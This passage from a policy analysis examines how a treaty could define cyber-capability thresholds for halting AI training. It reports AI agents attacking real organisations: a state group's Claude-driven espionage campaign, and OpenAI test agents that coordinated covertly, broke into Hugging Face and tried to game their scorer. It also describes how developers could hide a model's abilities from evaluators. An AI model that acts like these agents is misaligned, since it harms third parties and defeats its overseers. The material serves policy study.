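The time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack is no better as a measure. Lbath and colleagues found that it has not changed since 2022, which seems to count against widespread uplift, but the ShinyHunters affiliates usually started with stolen passwords and keys, which the measure doesn't cover. If thousands of beginners began using a flaw that professionals had already exploited, the number of victims would rise but the median time would stay the same. Ransomware counts can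 also leave out the new cases. The attacker who extorted the 17 organisations, for example, stole files without encrypting them.

### Whether models have crossed the novice line

The best argument that AI already lets novices hack is that criminals have succeeded with ordinary public models. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its most capable models, yet they included breaches that Anthropic says would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Free attack frameworks now let anyone copy these methods, including those used in the Chinese state campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. Together with RAND's finding that agents need almost no guidance, this makes it likely that a determined beginner can now break into poorly defended systems. If so, models reached this level before any states had agreed on a trigger.

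Sceptics can reply that a few dozen selected cases do not show widespread uplift, and that the harm was ordinary crime. Anthropic found that none of the 2026 operations depended on an entirely novel technique, and that people still chose the targets and handled the money. In several of the most serious operations, a person directed every step. Even if all 17 organisations had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than a hundredth of the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of a catastrophe. Recovery costs would increase the total, but not a hundredfold.

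Both arguments can be right, because the first is about what models make possible and the second is about how much damage has followed. Both also point to problems with using help to novices as the trigger for a halt. A trigger based on the ability to help a novice attack weak targets would require training to stop on the day the treaty took effect, while criminals kept the models they already use. If the trigger were widespread harm by novices, states would have to wait for crime statistics, which arrive late and also reflect many other causes.

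Anthropic, OpenAI and Google voluntarily publish case reports of AI misuse. If such a report could trigger a halt in a company's own training, the company would have good reason to look less hard for misuse. The country whose companies reported misuse most openly would also appear to have the most dangerous models.

States could instead halt training only when AI enables novices to cause severe harm. Among the company rules that Jackson and colleagues collected, Microsoft's High level covers AI that meaningfully helps low- to medium-skilled people carry out highly destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. One of the AI company Magic's conditions is more specific, requiring that a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million in computing would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

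The closest known case is a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that Anthropic traced to Changsha. Its AI agents searched for flaws around the clock, and the group confirmed several previously unknown ones in a major security product. But one of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, and Anthropic did not report any attack that disabled infrastructure. A threshold set at such attacks would, like a novice trial with active defenders, mostly measure whether the AI could get past good defences.

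## How much human direction an attack can have and still count as autonomous

The autonomous threshold assumes that a person gives the AI only a goal, but real intrusions rarely fit that description exactly. In the two best-documented cases, AI did nearly all the technical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps in one case, and nobody had asked for an attack in the other. Whether either attack was autonomous depends on which part of the human role a treaty uses to define autonomy. If it uses the wrong part, a state could stay below the threshold by keeping one person involved at a single step.

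### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded.

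The group had written software that ran many copies of Claude Code at once and connected them to ordinary security-testing programs. After a person entered a target, Claude mapped its systems, found flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords, moved through the network and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators approved the move from mapping to attacking, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of what to take. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Anthropic's estimate of "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign.

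Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort. It inferred this from the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several per second, but does not explain what it counted as a unit of work. Measured by time, the human share in its own examples was smaller, about 3% to 5%, not counting the time people spent writing the software. Finding and exploiting one flaw took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. Copying and sorting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

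The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous, or as important, as Anthropic claimed. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, asked why the attackers could get the models to do work that legitimate security professionals could not get them to do. Others pointed to the low success rate and compared AI to Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit. CyberScoop reported that the researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for a lack of transparency and said existing tools could already do what the company described.

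The campaign's low success rate and old tools are reasons to think it was not very dangerous, but they aren't evidence about how autonomous it was, since an attack with familiar tools can run without people. Tentler's doubt is relevant to its autonomy, but Anthropic published too little detail for outsiders to resolve it. A few months later, RAND's agents solved every challenge with almost no guidance, which makes the claim of autonomy easier to believe, though those challenges had no defenders.

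Sources also disagree somewhat about who did the planning. According to MITRE ATT&CK, the human operators broke the attacks into tasks for the agents. According to Anthropic, the group's software used Claude to divide up the work. If the operators had written the order of the steps into that software, Claude was following a human plan even when no one was giving it instructions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

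There is much better evidence about the July 2026 attack that led OpenAI to pause some of its training. OpenAI published its own account and let two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym test. Each agent was supposed to work alone. It was told to exploit one target through one specified flaw, and that any other route would fail.

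About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters switched off.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets on Hugging Face's live service, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one of these processes to having administrator-level access in several parts of the infrastructure in under 13 hours. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds up Hugging Face's daily figures to 17,613 recorded actions. Hugging Face cut off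 the agents on 13 July. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026) reports that Hugging Face attributed the campaign to an autonomous agent system when it disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face or to cooperate, but people created the conditions for both. They gave some agents enough budget to run for days, and some of the tasks were impossible. On 27 June, staff looked into an alert about an earlier run of the same test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents in that run were already passing messages and probing the network.

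Most of the direction came from other agents. One of them took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It also had other agents recruit volunteers for experiments that were likely to ruin the volunteers' chances of passing. By the time of the attack on Hugging Face, different agents had taken over as coordinators.

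The agents seem to have wanted to pass their test. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out the secret text that proves success on each task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a scorer to read their records and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have handed in the text. Much of this probably happened because some tasks were impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these.

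The two accounts also differ on whether the attack succeeded. OpenAI writes that the agents completed their objectives. Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer. Most of the leading agents stopped simultaneously early on 12 July, apparently because something external ended their runs, so nobody knows whether they would have found one. The agents took over a large part of a company's network, but it is doubtful that they achieved their objectives.

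The independent investigation also had limits. OpenAI set its scope, 7 to 13 July according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and could remove confidential material. The investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the records. But they had the raw reasoning from about 1,300 agent records, and no outsider has seen anything comparable for GTG-1002.

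The Hugging Face incident was one of several. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The agents that AISI was testing in August also acted outside their task, against real people. If Anthropic's models took the real systems for part of the test, they were carrying out their instructions against the wrong target, which differs from the Hugging Face case.

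### Six measures of autonomy

The table applies six possible measures to the two main cases.

| Measure | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions by AI | Mostly autonomous: 80% to 90%, by Anthropic's estimate | Autonomous: all of them, as far as anyone has found |
| Human decisions during the attack | Not autonomous if the limit is zero: four to six per campaign | Autonomous: none |
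| Hours of human work | Nearly autonomous: minutes per stage, plus writing the software and checking results | Autonomous: none spent on the attack |
| Who chose the target | Not autonomous: people | Autonomous: the agents |
| Who supplied the infrastructure | Not autonomous: people built and ran the attack software | Mixed: OpenAI's computers, plus outside systems that the agents took over |
| Would the attack have failed without the person? | Unclear: the approvals may have added little, but the checking may have mattered | Autonomous: no person took part |

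The Hugging Face attack counts as autonomous by almost every measure. Depending on the measure, GTG-1002 was anywhere from mostly autonomous to not autonomous at all, so a treaty's wording would determine whether a similar campaign counted.

The share of actions done by AI depends on what counts as an action. If a person had approved six of the 17,613 steps at Hugging Face, AI would still have done 99.97% of them. Counted that way, the handful of approvals in GTG-1002 would also be far less than 10% of the work, so Anthropic must have counted something else. Two governments could get very different percentages from the same records.

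Whether a human chose the target is a poor measure of autonomy, because someone always names the target in an ordered attack. An operator who tells an AI system to steal a particular aircraft maker's designs has given it only a goal. Whether a human supplied the infrastructure is also a poor measure. OpenAI's Critical clause on exploits, which Jackson and colleagues quote, covers "a tool-augmented model", so providing tools does not disqualify an attack. Providing them would matter only if they already contained the plan.

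The hours of human work an attack requires are the best indicator of how much damage attackers could do. If each of the four to six decisions in a GTG-1002 campaign took 2 to 20 minutes, an operator would spend between 8 minutes and 2 hours on each target and could handle 20 to 300 targets in a 40-hour week. The real number would be lower because this estimate leaves out time spent checking, but approvals on this scale would hardly limit the number of attacks, which is the main thing autonomy increases in the risk models.

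Meta's earlier framework, as Jackson and colleagues quote it, came close to measuring autonomy by cost. One of its scenarios was a fully automated break-in to a well-protected company, done either quickly or for much less than the black-market price. A cost limit reflects how attackers choose their methods. But black-market prices are hard to observe, and they will presumably fall as AI gets better at hacking, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

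### What the phrases in OpenAI's rules would cover

OpenAI's Critical clauses use the phrases "without human intervention" for exploits and "given only a high level desired goal" for attacks. GTG-1002 fits neither literally, because the operators intervened several times and gave approvals as well as a goal. It probably also fails the attack clause's requirement for novel strategies, since it relied on standard tools. Yet it would satisfy OpenAI's looser summary of the Critical level, "without a person guiding each step", because the operators left most steps to Claude. Anthropic's wording when it announced the campaign falls in between. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes the company as calling it an attack "without substantial human intervention", and lawyers would argue about the word "substantial" if a treaty used that phrase.

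The attack on Hugging Face clearly took place without human intervention. It fits the second phrase less neatly, because people had asked only for a narrow test to be passed and had ruled out the methods the agents used. The agents worked out the attack themselves, with less direction than the clause allows. It would be odd to call a model less autonomous because nobody asked it to attack.

Both clauses also concern what a model *can* do, and a person approving a step doesn't show that the model needed the approval. So a record of a real attack can show that a model met the threshold if nobody was involved, but if people took part, it doesn't establish whether the model could have carried out the attack alone.

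### Leaving one approval step in place

The number of human decisions in an attack is the easiest measure of autonomy to game. Suppose a treaty halted training once AI could complete an attack on a hardened target without human intervention. A developer could build its system to pause before the final step until someone pressed a button. The system would never complete an attack by itself, but anyone who bought or stole it would have to do almost nothing.

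Hours of human work are harder to inflate than the number of human decisions, since pressing a button takes a second. But a developer could still add many hours by requiring an operator to sit through the whole run, which takes no skill. A treaty could count only decisions that need hacking expertise, but the parties would have to agree on which decisions a beginner could have made.

The last measure, whether the attack would have failed without the person, works best. Evaluators can apply it by replacing the person with a simple program that approves every request and answers any question by telling the model to use its own judgement. Suppose a model reaches its objective in 12 of 20 runs with an expert operator and in 10 of 20 with the program. The operator adds little, so the treaty should treat the model as autonomous, with a 50% success rate. If the model succeeds in only 1 of 20 runs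 with the program, the operator was contributing something important, perhaps by throwing out false results, as the GTG-1002 operators had to.

To decide on a halt, evaluators would need only the runs with the program, which avoids arguments about how good the human operator was. AISI's ranges already work roughly this way, so the definition would not need a new kind of test.

Developers could still try to get around the test by training a model to refuse to continue until the operator supplies some real piece of information, which the program could not do. Evaluators would therefore need permission to change the model's instructions and scaffold, and perhaps to train it lightly, as they would for any other attempt to hide an ability. The program would also not hold back, as a human operator would, when an action might alert the defenders. That judgement makes no difference on a network without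 a security team, so the test would make the model look more independent than it would be against a real security team.

This measure often can't show how autonomous a past attack was. Nobody can rerun GTG-1002 without its operators, and Anthropic does not report how often the operators turned down a proposal. The campaign was close to autonomous if they approved nearly everything Claude suggested, but not if they rejected half of it.

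### Whether an unintended attack shows the same ability

An attack that nobody ordered is in one way stronger evidence of hacking ability than an ordered one. OpenAI's agents had no instructions, tools or training aimed at Hugging Face, but they still took over part of its network. An intelligence service that gave the same models a clear order and good attack software would probably do at least as well.

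But the agents could also choose any target that seemed useful and reachable. They got in with login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet, and only then exploited flaws in the company's own systems. An attacker ordered to break into a particular aircraft maker could not switch to an easier company. OpenAI describes Hugging Face as a hardened production environment, but neither investigation measured how well it was defended. The agents also weren't trying to stay in the network for months or damage it, so the attack is weak evidence about espionage or sabotage.

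The attackers also had a far larger token budget than in most tests. Their records often ran to many millions of tokens each. Even at an average of only 2 million, the 700 attackers would have used 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times what AISI usually allows for one run on its ranges. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached even with much more time. A test of one agent might therefore have missed what the group could do, so a treaty should specify how many agents evaluators may run together.

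The absence of unintended attacks is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability to attack. After the incident, OpenAI built a test with fake targets to see whether a model would attack the systems around its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of runs. Astra, which is much better at hacking, never did. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products, even though its weights, and so its abilities, were unchanged. Behaviour also varied among the agents on the message board, which had much the same training and tasks. The version of the METR report on LessWrong, a discussion site, quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

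Astra completed unrequested supply-chain attacks in almost a third of AISI's simulated runs, so the test with fake targets does not show that it is safe. The test does show that how often a model attacks depends heavily on how people set it up. A treaty should therefore count one confirmed autonomous intrusion into a hardened target as crossing the threshold, but should never accept a clean record as proof that a model is below it. Whether Hugging Face was a hardened target is harder to establish than how little anyone had told the agents to do.

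## Whether the threshold should be fixed or measured against defences

How hard a target is to attack depends on its defences, which change over time, so states have to decide whether a halt threshold should change with them. An **absolute threshold** halts training once a model has a stated ability, however good defences are. A **defence-relative threshold** halts it once AI-assisted attack has surpassed defence by a stated amount. The relative threshold more closely reflects the harm states want to prevent, but rivals would find it very hard to agree on whether models had crossed it. A fixed test on a target that evaluators update on a set schedule would avoid much of that disagreement.

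### What the existing wording measures

Most company thresholds are fixed, at least in their wording. Jackson and colleagues quote version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which lists the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". The threshold of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, covers automated attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" that could cause critical damage, so it applies however well the target is defended.

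Meta's earlier framework came closest to measuring the threshold against defences. One outcome it listed was the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-protected software "before defenders can find and patch them". A model would not meet this description if defenders found the same flaws first, however good it was at hacking. But the ability Meta listed beside this outcome was an absolute standard: finding and exploiting flaws reliably in complex real-world code. Meta could test its own model for that ability but had no way to test the world's defenders.

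OpenAI's Critical level is worded as a fixed threshold, but both of its clauses depend on the word "hardened". If good security practice is much better in 2028 than in 2026, a model that could break into the hardened systems of 2026 might fail against those of 2028, and so drop below Critical with no change to its weights. A treaty that used "hardened" without a date would therefore have a threshold that moves with defences, even though the parties had not negotiated that.

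### Why attackers might gain first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) give the main theoretical reason to take defences into account. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises their argument as saying that extra investment tends to help the attacker when total investment by both sides is low, and the defender when it is high.

Chauvin's formula for an attacker's stock of zero-days follows this pattern when both sides search equally well, and it can also be applied to a defender who searches less. Suppose again that a program has 1,000 serious flaws, and each month of AI search finds half the flaws the searcher has not yet found.

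| Attacker's months of search | Defender's months of search | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 250 |
| 3 | 3 | 109 |
| 2 | 1 | 375 |
| 6 | 3 | 123 |
| 3 | 0 | 875 |

A defender who always searches half as long as the attacker does worse at first but still catches up. A defender who never searches never catches up. Murphy and Stone stress that the theory assumes companies will invest in defence. They think this is fair for leading technology companies but not for what they call trailing-edge organisations.

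Whether the defender catches up also depends on how many flaws it fixes. If both sides search for three months but the defender fixes only 12% of the flaws it finds, the attacker has about 783 usable flaws instead of 109. Better discovery then helps the defender little, because it fixes so few of the flaws it finds.

Another model reverses the order, so defenders can lose an early advantage. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) assumes that attackers' AI can also undermine defenders' AI. It divides the effect of one more unit of attacking AI by that of one more unit of defensive AI, so a ratio below 1 means that defenders get more for their investment. The ratio rises as defensive AI grows, because attackers can gain more by undermining it. Whether the advantage shifts towards attackers or defenders may also depend on the technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*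 (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, with missiles probably favouring attack. States therefore could not safely assume that defenders will eventually have the advantage in hacking.

### How many of the flaws defenders have fixed

Evidence from 2026 suggests that finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. In April Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. By June it had expanded the programme to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*.

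The best result came from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in the browser over two weeks in early 2026. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July.

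Few of the flaws have a fix. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches for more than 135,000 flaws found by Anthropic and its partners. Anthropic (2026) also publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers. The security firm VulnCheck checked the public ledger behind that count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

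| What the count covers | Flaws | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Flaws found by 33 Glasswing organisations and by Anthropic, as of October | Over 135,000 | Over 9,300 | 7% |
| Entries in Anthropic's public ledger, counted by VulnCheck in November | 7,349 | 217 | 3% |

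The bottom row is too low, since VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The third row could be off in either direction, because one patch can fix several flaws and the figures come from a survey of partners. All of the counts also include reports that may not need a fix. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities. Even so, the figures don't seem to show that repair is keeping up. If maintainers fixed 100 of Anthropic's reported flaws a month, the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years.

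Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that people cannot check reports and write patches fast enough, and that some maintainers asked the company to slow down. It puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average presumably covers only flaws that had been patched, so the true delay is longer.

Companies can move faster on code they own. Anthropic's customers used Opus 4.7, a less capable public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026), IBM and Red Hat found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries, and rewrote the fixes for the older versions that customers still run so that they could apply them without upgrading first. Companies outside the programme have to wait for the public release.

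Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel for ten days in mid-October. The model produced 948 working exploits, at about $1,279 each, that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Each works only for someone who can already run code on that machine. Other contributors patched a little over 100 flaws of the same type in that time. OpenAI is reporting its finds and submitting patches, but an attacker with a similar model would have had about nine exploits for every flaw that others fixed.

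Attackers have not obviously exploited the backlog. Of the 442 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, it knows of only two that attackers have used. This is reassuring, but it is little evidence of what would happen if the same ability were widely available, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview mainly to defenders and keeps the details of unfixed flaws secret.

### The exposure window

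A defence-relative threshold needs a number for how far attack has outrun defence. One candidate is the exposure window, the time during which attackers have a working exploit and an organisation has not yet installed the fix. Counting both times from the day the fix comes out:

**exposure window = days to install the fix − days to write an exploit**

Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to write an exploit and organisations take 45 days to install a fix, leaving the organisations exposed for 15 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and nothing else changes, the exposure grows to 44 days. Installing fixes within 16 days would bring it back to 15 days, and installing them within one day would eliminate it.

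| | Days to exploit | Days to install | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| AI helps attackers only | 1 | 45 | 44 |
| Organisations also patch faster | 1 | 16 | 15 |
| Organisations patch within a day | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the treaty set its threshold at 30 days, training would halt in the second row and could resume in the third, although the AI model would be equally capable in both.

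The averages can mislead, however. If half of all organisations install fixes in 5 days and the other half in 85, the average is still 45. But the average window before AI is 27.5 days, because the quick half has no exposure and the slow half has 55 days. After AI it is 44 days, as in the table. Getting the quick organisations down to one day would shorten the window after AI only to 42 days, while getting the slow ones down to 45 days would shorten it to 24. The trigger would depend mostly on the organisations slowest to patch, which are also the least likely to keep good records.

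The 30-day figure is invented. In Lbath and colleagues' review, the median time for flaws that attackers are known to have used was two to five days, so AI could do little to shorten it. AI would make a larger difference to the thousands of flaws that nobody used to bother exploiting.

A recent Linux flaw shows how long a fix can take to reach users. Hackaday reports that developers fixed the serious kernel flaw in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major distributions, still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October. By then, their users had waited about two weeks for a fix they could install in the normal way. Anthropic's model had already written a working exploit for some servers, though Hackaday had seen no mass attacks by 6 November.

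Under the software industry's disclosure rules, researchers usually publish a flaw's details about 45 days after its patch comes out, to give users time to update. This delay protects users less if attackers can work out the flaw from the patch itself, as the open-weight model GLM 5.3 has done with Firefox fixes.

Patching is also only one part of defence. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender that can invest in preventing break-ins or in ending them quickly. Prevention makes break-ins rarer but doesn't shorten them. In one simulated case, a defender that could invest in both spent about a quarter less to deter attackers than one that could invest only in prevention. The exposure window would not reflect faster responses or intrusions that start with stolen passwords, so it fits a threshold for expert-level discovery much better than one for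 autonomous attack.

### When a fixed threshold halts training too soon

The best argument for a fixed threshold is that governments can check it without knowing anything about each other's defences, so none of them has to reveal how well its hospitals are protected. A government also can't avoid a halt by announcing a new patching programme.

The main weakness of a fixed threshold is that it could stop training when defenders are doing well. A threshold set at exploit writing would have halted training in spring 2026, just as Mozilla was using the new ability to fix hundreds of flaws. Sperisen and colleagues make the related point that tests measure how AI helps attackers but not how it helps defenders. Some of the gains for defenders are probably large. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites security providers that report cutting incident investigations from hours to minutes, although these firms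 sell the tools.

A fixed threshold also does not determine when the halt should end. Once a model has shown that it can write exploits for hardened browsers, later improvements in browser security will not change that result. States would need a separate rule for when training could resume.

### How governments could argue a relative threshold away

A relative threshold would allow the halt to end when defences caught up. It would also reward governments that invest in patching by letting them continue training for longer. These advantages are the reason to keep some link to defences in the treaty.

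But there is no agreed definition of the balance between attack and defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings, including how much damage attacks do, how vulnerable the parties are, and how difficult or efficient attacking is. Some people take rising defensive spending as a sign that attackers have the advantage, but it may also mean that defenders are catching up. A government that wanted a halt could correctly point out that maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, while one that opposed a halt could reply, also correctly, that attackers had used only two of 442.

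The result would also differ between countries. If exploits take one day to write, a country that installs fixes in a week is exposed for 6 days, while one that takes two months is exposed for 59. A treaty based on the weaker country's defences would halt everyone's training because of that country's neglected computers, but one based on the stronger country's would ignore most of the world's victims. The historian of technology Rebecca Slayton, whose work *Sovereign by necessity?* discusses, argues that the balance between attack and defence depends on the costs of building and managing skilled organisations, which fall unevenly.

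Governments can change these differences quickly. In June 2026 the United States required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the government exempted certain trusted partners, and international access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. Under a relative threshold, a decision like this could trigger a halt by weakening other countries' defences, even though no model had become better at hacking. CNA reports that the October version of Anthropic's access programme also gives the US government a say in who gets the fewest restrictions.

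Measuring the exposure window accurately would require each state to report how long its ministries and power companies take to install fixes. Enemies could use these reports to choose targets, so states would have good reason to leave out the worst results. They could report averages instead, but averages would not show the delays in the slower half of organisations, which matter most.

A final difficulty with measuring the threshold against defences is that patching figures describe the past few months, whereas a halt applies to a successor model that may arrive in half a year and stay in use much longer. If the model's weights are open, it could still be in circulation after defences have worsened.

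### A fixed test on a target that changes on schedule

States could combine a fixed threshold with one measured against defences by agreeing on a reference target and updating it at set intervals. The target would be a standard network with a current browser and operating system, configured according to published good practice. Every six months, say, a technical body would update the software and add any protections that had become common. The test would stay the same between updates. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be clear but adaptable, and a published schedule would allow both.

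The treaty could account for slow patching with a single number, the age of the newest update installed on the reference network. If that number were 14 days, evaluators would leave the last two weeks of fixes off the network and let the model study them. A model that could turn a fix into an exploit in a day could then attack the unpatched flaws, but one that needed 30 days could not. The test would reflect delays in patching without requiring any state to reveal how long its own systems stay exposed. Governments would still have to negotiate the number, but only once each time the reference network was updated, and before they knew how the next model would perform.

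The software is easy to replace, but rebuilding the whole network twice a year is unrealistic, since AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. Including an AI defender would make the target more realistic, but the parties would have to agree on who supplies it. China would be unlikely to accept a reference network that depended on a model the United States could withdraw. The treaty could therefore count only defensive tools that all parties can obtain and run themselves, such as open-weight models.

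A moving target can also become too strong. If the reference network follows the best-run companies while hospitals and water companies stay as they are, models could become far more dangerous to most of the world without ever passing the test. Measuring novice uplift against the best public model has a similar problem. To limit it, the treaty could use two targets, one with all available updates and one 45 days behind, like the organisations in the example. Success against the outdated target would require safeguards and more frequent inspections, and success against the up-to-date one would start a halt.

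Governments would still argue over each update, since those that wanted to keep training would want a harder target. If they could not agree, the old target should stay in force. It would become easier for models to beat as it aged, so governments that wanted to keep training would have a reason to agree to an update. A government that wanted a halt could block the update, but its own companies would have to stop training too.

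## Which thresholds rival states could observe without access to each other's models

A shared reference network would give governments a common test, but each could run it only on models it can use. Neither the United States nor China can inspect the other's models before release. A halt threshold would therefore have to rely on signs visible to outsiders or on agreed access. Of the three levels, expert-level exploitation is probably the easiest for a rival to check. Without access, though, the rival could check only months after the model first had the ability.

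### What a state can see from outside

A government can test a rival's released models through the developer's service or by downloading open weights. It can read what developers announce, investigate intrusions on its own networks, count the vulnerabilities that software makers disclose, and estimate how much computing power a rival uses for training.

Companies can announce test results quickly. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra the day after reaching that conclusion. But outsiders cannot repeat a company's private tests, and not every company has promised to act on them. Anterola and colleagues cite a count of twelve published company policies, of which nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. A company that announces nothing may have no cyber threshold, as is the case with Anthropic.

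A foreign government that saw a jump in fixed flaws, like the 271 in one version of Firefox, could infer that somebody had a very good model for finding them, but not whether the model could write exploits. The count would not include flaws that an intelligence service found and kept secret.

Computing power is the only one of these signs that can appear before the model exists. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who co-wrote a proposal for a ten-year pause in training, told Nautilus that training Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, at a Texas data centre larger than Central Park. He also said that chips leave long records of manufacture, sale and tax. But a large training run does not show that the model can hack, and rival states tracking computing power would miss small improvements made after training, like the $36 ones that Wei and colleagues measured.

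The table shows the other signs for each level. The times are rough and assume that nobody outside has special access.

| Level | What crossing it would leave | Time to appear | Causes of false alarms | Causes of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice uplift | A released model breaks into weak systems on simple instructions; later, more victims of simple attacks | Days or weeks after release for agent tests, months for trials with people, a year or more for crime figures | Better detection, new ready-made attack kits | The public version refuses; victims do not report |
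| Expert-level discovery and exploitation | A released model writes working exploits for agreed flaws; software makers fix many more serious flaws | Weeks after release for tests, months for disclosures | First searches of neglected code, mistaken reports, company publicity | The model is unreleased; a government keeps its flaws secret |
| Autonomous attack | A released model completes a defended test network; an intrusion shows no sign of human direction | Weeks after release for tests; days to months for a real intrusion | Ordinary automated tools, skilled people using AI, outages that look like attacks | Nobody uses the model to attack, or it attacks without detection |

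### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers already test American models. Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory compared GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 with Chinese models on 32 simulated attacks. In 17 of these, the model had to exploit one known flaw on one machine. Others required it to pick out the vulnerable machines on a network or use one break-in to reach the next machine, and three put a firewall in front of the target. A model passed a task if any of its five attempts worked.

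Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.280. The best Chinese model, Qwen3-max, scored 0.190, and Grok-4 scored 0.012. No model completed the longest chain of attacks. The laboratory could produce this comparison without access to the weights of any American model.

A government that disliked the result could still dispute it. According to the text of the study, no model got past any of the firewalls, but the scores include one success in three for three models, including the two leaders. If the text is right, Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score falls to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to about 0.21. If states set a threshold for hardened targets, they would need to know whether any model got past a firewall, and they would need the test logs to settle that.

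Liu and colleagues, the Fudan University team behind AgentCyberRange, later tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 refused to continue for safety reasons in 12 trials, which the team left out of its score. Criminals or spies who got around the refusals could do things that the testers never saw. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that results also rise with the computing budget, so a foreign laboratory with little money may underestimate a model's hacking ability.

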